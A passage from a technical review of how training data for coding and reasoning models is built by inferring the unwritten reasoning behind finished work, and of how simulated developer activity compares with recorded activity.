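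The paper proposes a hybrid method called P2T, which uses the developer's change to guide an agent that can't see the change. Language models first work backwards from the change to build a graph of facts and intermediate results that someone would need before making it. For Waitress, the graph might include the facts that the web standard permits the two unusual bytes and that task.py removes them. Each entry also includes a way to discover it, for example by reading a file or running a test, and links show which entries have to come first.

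The agent then works in a real environment. P2T generates several continuations of ten steps each, and may rewrite one step in a continuation to lead towards the next fact in the graph. The rewritten step may mention only files and names that the agent has already seen, and a language model checks that the step's reasoning follows from the observations so far. The agent continues from the rewritten step on its own. P2T selects the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps its first half, and repeats the process. If the final code fails the tests, P2T discards the whole trajectory.

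On SWE-Bench Verified, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on these trajectories scored 50.4%, compared with 39.6% for one trained on ordinary successful rollouts. The score was 42.4% when the P2T data was cut to the same number of trajectories as the ordinary set. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more examples, including some from tasks that the agent could not solve without guidance. Removing the checks on rewritten steps lowered the score with the full P2T data to 43.2%, so it matters whether the agent could have justified a step at the time.

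P2T produces trajectories closer to a session someone could have had than the other reconstruction methods do, because its searches and test results are real. But the graph shows what a fix requires, and many routes through it are possible. The developer may have taken a different route from the reconstructed one, or may have found the answer by luck and understood it afterwards.

The table compares the material that each method uses.

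| Method | Real | Inferred or generated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Finished files, folder structure, imports | Task brief, file order, decisions about what to read, all thoughts | Earlier versions, test results, errors, reverted edits |
| *daVinci-Dev*: pull requests | Issues, descriptions, original files, committed edits in order; comments and reviews in the general collection | Which files the developer found, summaries, rewritten commit messages | Searches, files read but not changed, uncommitted edits, results of running code |
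| Singhal and colleagues: pull requests and commit histories | Issues, discussions, files, committed edits | Only the selection and layout | Searches, uncommitted edits, reasoning that nobody wrote down |
| *daVinci-Dev* and *Nanbeige 4.2-3B*: rollouts | The project, the agent's actions, results of running code | Task descriptions, at least in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* | The developer's own steps and reasoning |
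| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*: rollouts without execution | The project, the agent's searches and edits | The agent's expectations of how the code will behave | Results of running code, the developer's own steps |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | The agent's actions, test results, the original project as a starting point | The specification, some changes to the reference code and tests | The project's real development |
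| *daVinci-Agency* | The order of linked pull requests, the agent's actions | Task descriptions, a language model's grades and feedback | The developer's steps within each pull request |
| *From Patches to Trajectories* | The developer's change as a hidden guide, the agent's actions, results of running code | The graph of required facts, some rewritten steps | The developer's actual route to the change |

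## Inferring the unwritten reasoning behind finished work

Many lines of reasoning could have led to the same finished code, so a pipeline that adds thoughts to the code has to choose among them. The same problem arises with a proof, a court opinion or a short story, and researchers have worked on all of these. They call the missing reasoning a latent thought, after the statistical term for something unobserved that influences the data.

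### Which thought was likely, and which predicts the result

Let *x* be the finished work and *z* the thought behind it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, write the probability of the two together as

$$p(z, x) = p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

The first factor, the prior, is the probability that someone who faces the task thinks *z*. The second, the likelihood, is the probability that someone who thinks *z* then produces *x*. Recovering a person's reasoning means estimating the posterior, the probability of a thought given the finished work. By Bayes' rule,

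$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)} \propto p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate thought, so their ranking depends on the product of prior and likelihood.

The perplexity search that Zeng and colleagues apply to code uses only the likelihood. The real file is fixed, so lowering its perplexity means raising *p*(*x* | *z*). The search therefore finds the text that best predicts the result, which may be one that hardly anyone would think. In the extreme case, *z* can contain *x*, which brings the likelihood close to 1.

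Two invented accounts of the Waitress fix show how far the two rules can diverge. In the tidy one, the developer reasons from the web standard straight to the faulty line. In the other, the developer edits the wrong file, undoes the edit and finds the line by searching.

| Account (illustrative numbers) | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy rationale | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 27% |
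| Trial and error | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 73% |

The tidy rationale has the higher likelihood because it almost always leads to this edit, whereas trial and error could have led to a different fix. A rule that maximises likelihood therefore selects the tidy rationale. But in this example few developers think that way, and if these are the only two candidates, the probability of trial and error is 0.120 / (0.045 + 0.120), or about 73%.

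The answer depends on the prior. The likelihoods favour the tidy account by three to one, so trial and error is more probable only if its prior is more than three times as high. If its prior were twice as high, the tidy account would have a posterior of 60%. To know which case applies, someone would have to measure how often developers work in each way.

### Why more repositories don't provide the prior

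It might seem that a large enough collection of code would reveal how developers think. But a collection of finished work provides only *p*(*x*), the distribution of results. Take any rule *q*(*z* | *x*) for attaching thoughts to results, however absurd, and define a joint model as *p*(*x*) *q*(*z* | *x*). The probabilities of all the thoughts for a given result add up to 1, so

$$\sum_z p(x)\,q(z \mid x) = p(x)$$

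The model fits the finished work perfectly whichever rule it uses to infer the reasoning. One rule could attach a confident plan to every commit, and another could describe every commit as a lucky accident. Both would predict the same commits, so collecting more commits would not help anyone choose between them. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, which means the data can't determine the quantity of interest without further assumptions.

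Assumptions about the likelihood help only to a point. If a developer who has read the web standard and one who only sees the test pass are equally likely to delete the Waitress line, the likelihoods cancel:

$$\frac{p(z_1 \mid x)}{p(z_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid z_1)}{p(x \mid z_2)} \times \frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)} = \frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)}$$

Seeing the code then does not change the odds. A review comment or an intermediate commit can change them, because it adds information to *x*.

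Ruan and colleagues get their prior from a language model. They argue that such models can already reason and infer what people think, so a model's estimate of which thoughts are plausible is a strong starting point. This is a reasonable solution to the technical problem, and the model's training text includes forum posts and other accounts of how people worked something out. But people choose what to put in these accounts and usually write them for a reader. A model trained on them learns which explanations people write, and these may differ from what people think while working. Recordings of people thinking aloud would be more direct evidence of those thoughts.

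### Adding thoughts to mathematical web pages

Ruan and colleagues regard published text as a compressed form of a longer thought process, and expect a model to learn more from each page if someone restores the missing parts. They divide math web pages into chunks of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, then writes a thought for each chunk, given that chunk and the three before it.

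The model is prompted to supply missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. For example, one page on principal component analysis, a statistical method, includes the step of shifting the data so that its mean is zero. The reason given in the generated thought is that the variances would otherwise be misleading. That explanation would help a student, but an author who has used the method many times may just have remembered the step.

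During training, each thought is equally likely to come before or after its chunk. The model learns to use thoughts to predict text when the thought comes first, and to infer thoughts from text when it comes second. The model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues limited most versions to the same 480 million tokens of original text, and trained every version on 8 billion tokens in total, counting repeats and synthetic text. They tested the versions on competition problems from MATH and school word problems from GSM8K.

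| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts paired with their own chunks | 25.4% | 33.6% |

These comparisons show that the amount of training can't account for the whole gain. Neither can GPT-4o-mini's fluent wording, since the same model also wrote the paraphrases. Adding reasoning to the paraphrases helped a great deal, and keeping the thoughts separate from the original text helped further.

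The row with unrelated chunks gives the best evidence on whether a thought has to fit its text. Compared with repeated pages, paired thoughts raised the MATH score by 19.6 points, and mismatched thoughts raised it by 16.6. On GSM8K, mismatched thoughts gave only about half the gain that paired thoughts did. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from how their design models thoughts and text together. That fits the GSM8K result better than the MATH result, where GPT-4o-mini's reasoning produced most of the gain even next to the wrong text. The mismatched version also left out the markers that separate thoughts from text, so the pairing alone may not explain even the remaining gap.

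### A model that improves its own thoughts

Ruan and colleagues also had TinyLlama write the thoughts itself, in a loop called Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts. The model first learns from a small set of thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. It then proposes several thoughts for each new chunk, usually four, and the program gives each one a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(z, x)}{q(z \mid x)} = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

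Here *q*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the model generates *z* given the chunk. The program picks one thought at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the next version of the model trains on the selected thoughts.

Unlike the perplexity search, this procedure includes the prior. In the Waitress example, suppose the model proposes the tidy rationale 80% of the time and trial and error 20% of the time. The weights are 0.045 / 0.8 ≈ 0.056 for the tidy rationale and 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6 for trial and error. Over many proposals, the total weights are proportional to 0.8 × 0.056 = 0.045 for the tidy rationale and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for trial and error, so the program chooses trial and error 73% of the time. The weighting corrects for the model proposing tidy rationales too often, but with only four proposals the correction is approximate.

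However, the procedure can't correct a mistaken prior. If the model had learned from tidy examples and its priors were reversed, with 0.4 for the tidy rationale and 0.05 for trial and error, the same calculation would give the tidy rationale a probability of 96%. More proposals would only bring the program closer to that wrong answer. In the real experiment, the prior started from thoughts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 240 million tokens of web pages, under a prompt that asked for concise, declarative language.

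The loop worked as a training method. Ruan and colleagues retrained the model several times on the same 1.92 billion tokens of original text, each time with thoughts generated by the previous version. MATH scores rose for three rounds, or for four when the researchers fine-tuned the models on similar problems before testing. The models also beat one trained on the same total number of tokens using only the original text, and scores rose with the number of proposals per chunk, up to eight, the most the researchers tried. Without fine-tuning, GSM8K scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of models trained on raw text.

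### Thoughts for court opinions

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, try to imitate how people think as well as what they think. They took 150,000 passages from scientific and mathematical web pages and another 150,000 from American court documents. They had the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, write a thought to go before each passage, and trained the base version on the passages with or without the thoughts.

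Much of the apparent spontaneity comes from their prompt, which instructs the model to start with "OK", to recall relevant knowledge with phrases such as "Wait, what was that formula again?", and to consider two or three approaches before choosing the one that best fits the text. The generated thoughts therefore contain hesitations and rejected alternatives whether or not the text's author had any.

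In one example, the passage is a court opinion in which Justice Bradley holds that a toll bridge is a public work. The generated thought begins, "I need to convince the court that this toll bridge is a public work." It predicts the text well, since it includes plans to compare the bridge with turnpikes and railroads and to cite Comyns's Digest, all of which the opinion does. But it is written as if Bradley were an advocate, although the passage itself says that he was delivering the opinion of the court.

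Ishibashi and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The base model scored 65.8%. Ordinary training on the legal passages raised the score to 66.7%, while training with thoughts raised it to 68.1%. For the scientific passages, the scores were 67.3% and 69.1%. Training with thoughts had the largest advantage on questions that GPT-4o had rated very hard, where it scored 7.9 points higher than ordinary training for both kinds of passage. The model trained on legal thoughts also scored higher on science questions than the model trained ordinarily on legal passages, 68.3% to 66.2%, so some of what it learned was not specific to law.

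The thoughts more than doubled the text, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared models trained on the same number of tokens. They did not test paraphrases. The sample answers in the test prompts also used the format of the generated thoughts, which was familiar only to the models trained on them. Format can affect scores considerably. On GSM8K, the base model, without further training, scored 65.4% after one example in the thought format and 58.3% after five in a standard format.

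### Working backwards from good writing

In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) developed the perplexity search for creative and professional writing, where no program can check an answer. Their 20,000 examples come from writing forums, classic literature and public collections of requests and responses. For the classics, GPT-4o invented requests that the opening paragraphs could have answered. A language model wrote a plan for each finished piece, and the search then revised the plan.

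Because this rule has no prior, the prompts have to discourage bad solutions. They forbid copying the finished piece, require frequent use of "wait" and "hmm", and ban the past tense so that the text sounds like planning. But they also require the piece to seem like "the inevitable product of your thinking", which favours tidy accounts with hesitations added for style. The researchers also discarded plans in which hesitations continued into the last tenth, because these could teach a model never to stop thinking. This is sensible for training, but it excludes plans in which the imagined author had doubts until the end.

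The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples together with public reasoning data. It averaged 71.8 out of 100 across the six subject areas of WritingBench, where another language model grades the writing. The average fell to 68.0 when the model was trained on the original plans instead of the revised ones, and to 62.7 without any of the 20,000 examples. Leaving out the examples removes the good writing along with the plans, so the drop to 62.7 doesn't measure the value of the plans alone. The comparison between original and revised plans keeps the writing the same, but the revised plans are also longer and more detailed.

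Removing the prompts for "hmm" and "wait" lowered the literature and arts score from 70.6 to 62.0. Wang, Que and colleagues suggest that these markers teach flexibility. If so, hesitation can be useful in training even when it is prompted.

Later methods also use a model's predictions to select reasoning. *REER-PT* (2026) adds short pieces of reasoning to ordinary pre-training text where they make the continuation easier to predict, and reports gains of up to 2.07 points with 680-million-parameter models. *OPERA* (2026) generates several candidate steps whenever a model reconsiders its reasoning, and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, which is the most probable continuation according to the model. However, a step that is probable according to a model may still be unusual for a person.

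### Imagining a reader instead of the author

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to imagine an expert analysing a finished text, then append the resulting thought to the text. The analysis may be poor, but it can't misrepresent how the text's author worked because it makes no claim about that.

They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on text with added thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the model trained on plain text. The plain-text model was trained on about three times as many documents, since thoughts made up much of the other model's 100 billion tokens. These gains are among the largest in this line of research, even though the added thoughts were not presented as those of the documents' authors.

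The comparison has no paraphrase control, though, and the thoughts came from Qwen3-8B, a finished model that had received far more training. Some of the gain is probably distillation, in which one model learns from a more capable model's output.

Two smaller experiments suggest that better inference is not the main source of the benefit. Wang, Yang and colleagues first used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, to write thoughts for a later stage of training. The trained model then did better on most tests, rising from 72.0% to 75.5% on a set of 500 MATH problems. The researchers suggest that a small model may write thoughts that are easier for another model to learn from. They also trained a model specifically to reconstruct the thinking that led from a question to an answer, and used it to write the thoughts. Results improved slightly on most tests, but the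 score for writing short functions fell from 64.6% to 57.3%.

### Separating reasoning from paraphrase and longer training

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison of added reasoning with plain paraphrase. They gave a 300-million-parameter model 200 million tokens of real web text and tuned the training settings separately for each method, so that no method lost merely because it trained for too short or too long. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, wrote up to 32 additions for each document.

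They measured how well the trained model predicted new web text, then estimated how much real text ordinary training would have needed to do equally well. For separate paraphrases, it would have needed 1.48 times as much. Joining all the paraphrases of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64. Inserting thoughts that explain how each part of the document leads to the next raised it to 1.80, although a thought averaged 424 tokens and a paraphrase 708. The average score on three question-answering tests rose by 5 points with separate paraphrases, 6 with joined paraphrases and 9 with inserted thoughts.

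Part of the advantage over separate paraphrases therefore comes from longer connected documents. The step from 1.64 to 1.80 is better evidence that the thoughts themselves help. The model could also train on the long documents for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting new text. With the settings that suited separate paraphrases, the long documents kept an advantage, but it no longer grew with the number of additions.

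Kim and colleagues say they worry more about distillation when the synthetic text consists of thoughts than when it consists of paraphrases. To check, they trained a student model five times as large and found that it gained more from the synthetic text than the smaller one did. They would expect the opposite if the text only helped weak students catch up with their teacher. But the larger student was still much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so the test doesn't rule out distillation.

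*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrases. Added thoughts may work partly because they also make a text more like a lesson. The study also found that using a model larger than one billion parameters hardly improved most kinds of rewriting.

### Useful thoughts and faithful thoughts

Defenders of inferred thoughts can accept most of this. Textbook solutions seldom show how anyone first solved the problem, but students still learn from them. If the aim is a model that reasons well, the evidence from text supports the method, and the best controls suggest that paraphrase and extra computation do not fully explain the benefit. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) already treats inserting thoughts into ordinary text as a step in a broader training recipe.

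Real human reasoning may be worse training material than reasoning written by a language model. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models learned less from correct solutions written by people than from solutions written by a language model, including ones with wrong answers. When a language model paraphrased the human solutions without adding details, a 9-billion-parameter model learned more from the paraphrases than from any other set. The paraphrases were presumably closer to text to which the model already assigned high probability. Choosing training data to raise test scores may therefore lead away from how people express their reasoning, even when the data starts as human solutions.

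The second argument in defence is that inference will improve with scale. Ruan and colleagues found that more proposals and more rounds produced better thoughts, and a stronger model should notice clues that a weaker one misses. For example, it might have recognised that Justice Bradley was a judge. But scale can help only when the answer can be inferred from the finished work and the model's general knowledge, so it can't settle questions such as whether the Waitress developer tried another file first.

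None of these research teams compared the inferred thoughts with a record of what the work's authors had been thinking, and higher test scores can't replace that comparison. A test of faithfulness would need finished work whose authors had left an independent record of their thinking, for example by thinking aloud. The model would see only the finished work and estimate the probability of claims that the record can confirm or refute, such as that the developer had suspected another file or already knew the standard. About 73% of the claims it rated 73% likely should turn out to be true.

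The model should also do better than someone who knows only what is typical. Suppose two developers made the same change for different reasons. If the model's account of one fits the other equally well, it has inferred how such changes usually come about, but nothing specific to either developer. That might be enough to teach a model how people generally work, if the typical pattern is right. To check the pattern, the researchers would need to compare how often false starts, lucky guesses and changes of plan occur in the inferred thoughts and in the recorded ones.

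A partial test would be easier with AI agents, because their written reasoning is often recorded. A researcher could hide an agent's reasoning, infer it from the finished code, and compare the two. Success would show that a method can recover written reasoning when its prior is good, but the prior for human reasoning would still have to come from data on people.

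## Simulated developer activity compared with recorded activity

Researchers can check part of a language model's prior about how people work by having the model invent work sessions and comparing them with recordings. The comparison covers only actions, since neither kind of session contains anyone's private thoughts. In the largest such study of programming, Li and colleagues recorded 1,246 developers and paired each recording with a simulated trace.

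### How the study paired its traces

The developers worked on websites, servers, databases and algorithms. They were paid to run the recording add-on for three days while working on their own active projects. The add-on logged about 3,700 events per person. For each edit, it stored the file, the time, the text inserted and deleted, and the surrounding code.

Each simulated trace had to match the real trace in length and developer background, and use the same eight types of operation. Sharing operation types rules out some trivial explanations for a difference, such as the simulator having no way to run a test. But the simulator did not have to perform the same task as the developer.

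### Operations, pauses and detours

About 40% of the real operations were cursor selections (placing the cursor or highlighting text), and about 13% were view switches. The simulated traces consisted mostly of editing and navigation, usually one edit after another or an edit followed by navigation. Li and colleagues conclude that developers spend a lot of time reading and inspecting code before they change it. That is plausible, but event counts don't measure time, and a single click can produce a cursor event. Part of the gap may also reflect the level of detail, since a person describing an hour of programming wouldn't list every click.

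In the real traces, pauses between events cluster near 0.1 seconds and again at tens of seconds, while the simulated pauses have a single peak near one second. Some of the shortest gaps probably come from one act that the add-on logged as several events, since a tenth of a second is very short for two separate decisions. The long pauses are more interesting because developers could be reading, thinking or waiting for a program to finish, and the simulated developers seldom stop for that long.

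Li and colleagues illustrate the third difference, detours, with one pair of traces. In the real trace, a developer fixing a crash in a website's login code runs the program, opens a settings file and the project's introduction, returns to the login code, and looks up a function in another file. The developer then adds a check for a missing value, undoes it, and adds a different check. A test fails, so the developer corrects the code and runs the tests again. In the simulated trace, the developer opens a file, finds the function, edits it twice, adds a test and runs it.

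Li and colleagues mark six of the sixteen real operations as redundant, but they made that judgement knowing the outcome. Checking a file that turned out to be irrelevant may still have helped the developer rule something out. The paired traces also come from different tasks, and tracking down a crash naturally takes more searching than adding a feature to a known function. Li and colleagues report that simulated traces rarely contain detours, but they give no count, so this finding is less well supported than those about operations and pauses.

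### Training on real and simulated traces

The study also tested whether the difference matters for training. The model reads a stretch of activity and predicts what the developer intends to do next. In one example, a developer writes a function that retries failed requests, then opens several files that make such requests. The reference answer is that the developer wants to use the new function in those files. Another language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the reference answer.

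Li and colleagues trained three small models on the real traces, the simulated ones, or the simulated ones followed by the real ones. The table gives the share of correct first answers, with approximate counts in brackets. The counts assume the 759 test items reported in the results, although the dataset description gives 774. Some percentages don't correspond to a whole number of items, perhaps because they are averages over several runs.

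| Training | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% (19) | 2.24% (17) | 1.84% (14) |
| Simulated | 1.97% (15) | 1.65% (12–13) | 1.32% (10) |
| Real | 5.84% (44) | 4.93% (37) | 3.76% (28–29) |
| Simulated, then real | 7.63% (58) | 6.52% (49–50) | 5.21% (39–40) |

The counts are small enough for chance to matter. If two models get *a* and *b* items right, and both numbers are a small part of the test, the standard error of the difference is roughly

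$$\sqrt{a+b}$$

A difference should be about twice its standard error to count as strong evidence. For Qwen, training on real data beat training on simulated data by 29 items, with a standard error of about 8, and the advantage is also clear for the other two models. Training on real data also beat no training, though for LLaMA the difference only just meets this threshold.

The evidence that simulated data does harm is much weaker. Qwen lost four items, with a standard error of about 6. When Qwen trained on simulated data first and real data second, it gained 14 items over real data alone, with a standard error of about 10. All three models moved in the same direction each time, which is suggestive, but they shared their training data and test items. An item-by-item comparison could be more precise than this rough calculation. The two-stage models also trained on more examples, and the study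 has no control that trained on the real data for longer.

### Why real traces may have had an advantage

Even the clear result has more than one possible explanation, because the reference answers are also inferred thoughts. Nobody asked the developers what they intended. A language model read the recordings in windows of 50 operations, marked where each intention seemed to begin and end, and described it. The pipeline kept segments with substantial edits or a request to an AI assistant, and a language model checked that each was coherent. Two experts then corrected the descriptions. The reference answers still rest on much fuller evidence than a commit provides.

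The same procedure produced the labels for the real training data and the test set. The simulator supplied the intentions for the simulated traces, and these may have differed from the other labels in style or level of detail. Li and colleagues trained on the earlier recorded samples and tested on the later ones. Because the recording lasted only three days, many developers and projects probably appear in both sets. A model trained on real traces could therefore benefit from training data that shares projects or a label style with the test set, as well as from realistic behaviour.

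Another experiment suggests that the missing cursor movements were not the main problem. Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 103 items right from full traces, 97 from traces without cursor selections (the most frequent operation in the log), and only 32 from traces without edits.

The task also differs from programming, since a model could be good at predicting a developer's next request but bad at carrying it out, or the reverse. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the gains in bug fixing from reconstructed pull requests. Other researchers can submit models for testing on a controlled platform, but they can't freely inspect the raw recordings, which may contain companies' private code. This makes it hard to check the count of detours or test other explanations for the gap.

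### Comparisons outside programming

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, found a similar gap in general computer work. They recorded more than 500 hours of activity, mostly by students, and looked at the intervals between uses of AI assistants. They measured how unevenly these were spaced with a burstiness score,

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

where μ is the average interval and σ is the standard deviation. Perfectly regular events give −1, events at random moments give about 0, and long silences between rapid bursts give values close to 1. The real score was 0.787, which means that the standard deviation was about eight times the average. The researchers then had a language model decide, at the same candidate moments, whether to turn to an assistant. Its score was 0.166, close to random timing.

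In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues trained models to predict when a user needs help, using either 741 real or 741 synthetic examples. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy was 57.3% without this training, 62.1% after training on synthetic data and 74.0% after training on real data. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 51.7%, 54.8% and 63.5%. Real data again produced better results than synthetic data, but this time synthetic data alone also improved accuracy. This task is easier, with only two possible answers, and the untrained models answered "yes" far too often. Training on either dataset could have helped by correcting that bias.

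Shopping records show more clearly how simulated behaviour differs from real behaviour. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, the best prompted model predicted only 11.86% of customers' next actions exactly. Customers searched 2.82 times per session on average, while the models tended to keep their first search, use filters, and buy something. After one customer searched for "tee conector", Claude predicted a click on a product, but a small model trained on real sessions correctly predicted that the customer would fix the spelling. The researchers suspect that models behave this way because developers optimise them to complete tasks. If so, a model that writes a programmer's session may also show the programmer finishing the task more directly than real programmers do.

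Simulated people are also unusually easy to deal with in other settings. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users of a video platform were too active, too positive and too similar to one another. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer service agents succeeded with up to 77.8% of simulated customers but only 63.6% of real ones.

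### When the goal or the result is real

A reconstructed trajectory has to end in a real change, unlike the simulated traces in the study by Li and colleagues. Looking at simulations that start from something real helps in judging which findings also apply to reconstructed trajectories.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones who had the same goals. The researchers extracted the person's goal from each of 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations with an AI assistant, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They grouped the conversations by how the user behaved and measured the distance between the real and simulated distributions, where zero means no difference.

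Giving the simulators real goals did not make their behaviour realistic. For coding, the closest simulator was at a distance of 0.246 from real users. Two sets of real users with similar goals were only 0.028 apart, so ordinary variation between people doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues made no such comparison between groups of real developers. For writing, the best simulator was at 0.411, even though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The simulators resembled real users fairly closely in what they requested and what background they gave, but less closely in how they communicated. Some of the gap may exist because the simulated users talked to a different assistant.

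The closest test of reconstruction is *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which used records from Pencil Code, a website where students learn to program. Each recorded trace contains the successive versions of a program that a student ran. For comparison, the researchers built synthetic traces from the students' final programs, using a simple rule that only adds lines. They trained one small model on each kind of trace, then had both models continue broken programs by students whose work was not in the training data.

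The model trained on real traces reached a program that ran without errors in 60% to 64% of cases, compared with 39% to 45% for the model trained on rebuilt traces. The rebuilt traces only added lines, which might have kept the model from learning to remove a faulty one. A second rule could therefore add or delete any number of lines anywhere, but the model trained on those traces reached only 40% to 41%. Ross and colleagues think this rule failed because it treated all lines alike, whereas students make more mistakes in some parts of a program, such as function definitions.

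This suggests that adding detours to a reconstruction is not enough if they occur in the wrong places. A language model would probably choose more plausible mistakes than a random rule, so the gap may be a different size for the methods that Zeng and colleagues or *daVinci-Dev* use. The students were also beginners, and a program that runs may still do the wrong thing. But whichever method fills in the steps, a finished program contains no direct evidence of where its author went wrong.

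Of Li and colleagues' findings, the lack of detours is therefore the most likely to apply here. In the trajectories that Zeng and colleagues generated, the imagined programmers never see a test fail or undo an edit. The finding about the narrow range of operations should apply too, since those programmers can only read files, write files and finish. The finding about pauses matters less, because these methods don't try to reproduce timing.

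The training result is the least certain to carry over. Reconstructed trajectories contain real code, and those from pull requests also contain real edits, which were the most informative part of the traces in the experiment with Claude. They could teach a model a lot about which changes people make, even if they poorly represent how people arrive at them. A direct test would be to train one model on developers' recorded sessions and another on reconstructions from the resulting commits, then give both the same tasks.

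Even working out which edits belonged to the same commit is difficult. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) gave coding agents 800 squashed changes and asked them to sort the edits back into the original commits. The best agent scored 0.46 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random grouping scores about 0. One simple method did much better on artificially mixed commits than on real ones, so tests on artificial data can be misleading here too.

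### Models trained on recordings, and agents doing the work

Models can imitate people's behaviour more closely when they train on recordings of it. *ParaStudent* (Niousha, Miroyan et al., 2025) trained small models on students' successive attempts at programming homework to predict a student's next attempt. On familiar problems, the share of tests that the predicted code passed differed from the real share by 28 percentage points on average. For GPT-5, which was only instructed to act like a student, the difference was 61 points, more than for much smaller models with similar instructions. This was probably because GPT-5 solved problems that the students had not yet solved.

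A model that writes more like a person does not necessarily write better. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded ten graduate students writing research papers and trained a model on 80% of their roughly 62,000 edits. The trained model moved between planning, drafting and revising more like people do, while the original model tended to stay in one stage. But all three human judges preferred the original model's text for fluency and coherence. The trained model's edits also matched its stated intention in 16 of 100 rounds, compared with 38 for the original. The study used only ten writers and an 8-billion-parameter model, so the worse results may come from this particular training and not from working like a person in general.

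Rollouts avoid invented test results, but the agents that produce them don't necessarily work as people do. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 430 human trajectories with those of two AI agents, Codex and MLEvolve, on the same seven machine learning competitions. People's edits changed the basic approach, for example by replacing the type of model, in 25% of steps, compared with 9% for Codex and 58% for MLEvolve. Both agents used the same language model, so the program that organises an agent's work can affect its behaviour as much as the model does.

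The best human competitors also went back to approaches they had set aside, in 9% of the versions where that was possible. Codex did so once in all its runs and MLEvolve never did. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the people worked for up to several weeks and the agents for twelve hours. The human records also contain only versions that people chose to save and publish. Yan and colleagues gave Codex a short planning prompt based on what the human competitors did. Of six practices they measured, three moved towards the human level and three moved further away.

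## What recordings of people at work capture and miss

Recording people at work removes the need to guess what they did, but how much a recording captures depends on the method. An add-on can log events inside a code editor, other software can record the whole screen and keyboard, and people can say their thoughts aloud while they work.

### Editor logs

CodingTracker's logs included edits that never appeared in a commit, and the recordings of 1,246 developers included the cursor movements and file switches between edits. Once a developer has installed a logging add-on, recording takes almost no further effort. Sergeyuk and colleagues could analyse 151.9 million events from 800 developers because JetBrains, which makes the editors, had already collected them.

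Logs record events precisely, but what the events mean is often unclear. Sergeyuk and colleagues estimated how often developers reused outside code by counting pastes that did not follow a copy inside the editor. This is a sensible rule, but the log doesn't show whether the text came from a website, a colleague or a chatbot. The researchers also measured interruptions by counting how often developers returned to the editor from another window. The monthly count grew by about 6.4 each month among users of the built-in AI assistant and shrank by about 7.6 among non-users, but the logs don't include what either group did in the other windows.

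An editor log may miss much of a developer's work. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study by Amann and colleagues in which developers interacted with Microsoft's Visual Studio for 25% of their time. In another study, Minelli and colleagues attributed 70% of developers' time to understanding code. If the Waitress developer spent ten minutes reading the web standard in a browser, an editor log would contain a ten-minute gap.

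### Screen and keyboard capture

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded activity across the whole computer. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Their software logged mouse and keyboard actions with accompanying screenshots. Four AI agents did the same tasks, producing another 64 trajectories.

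With this method, the Waitress recording would include the web standard and the passage on the screen. But the raw data is hard to use. An average human session contained 5,831 actions, many of them single key presses. Merging consecutive key presses, consecutive scrolls, and the two clicks of each double click reduced the average to 981. The agents took only 34 actions on average, partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action.

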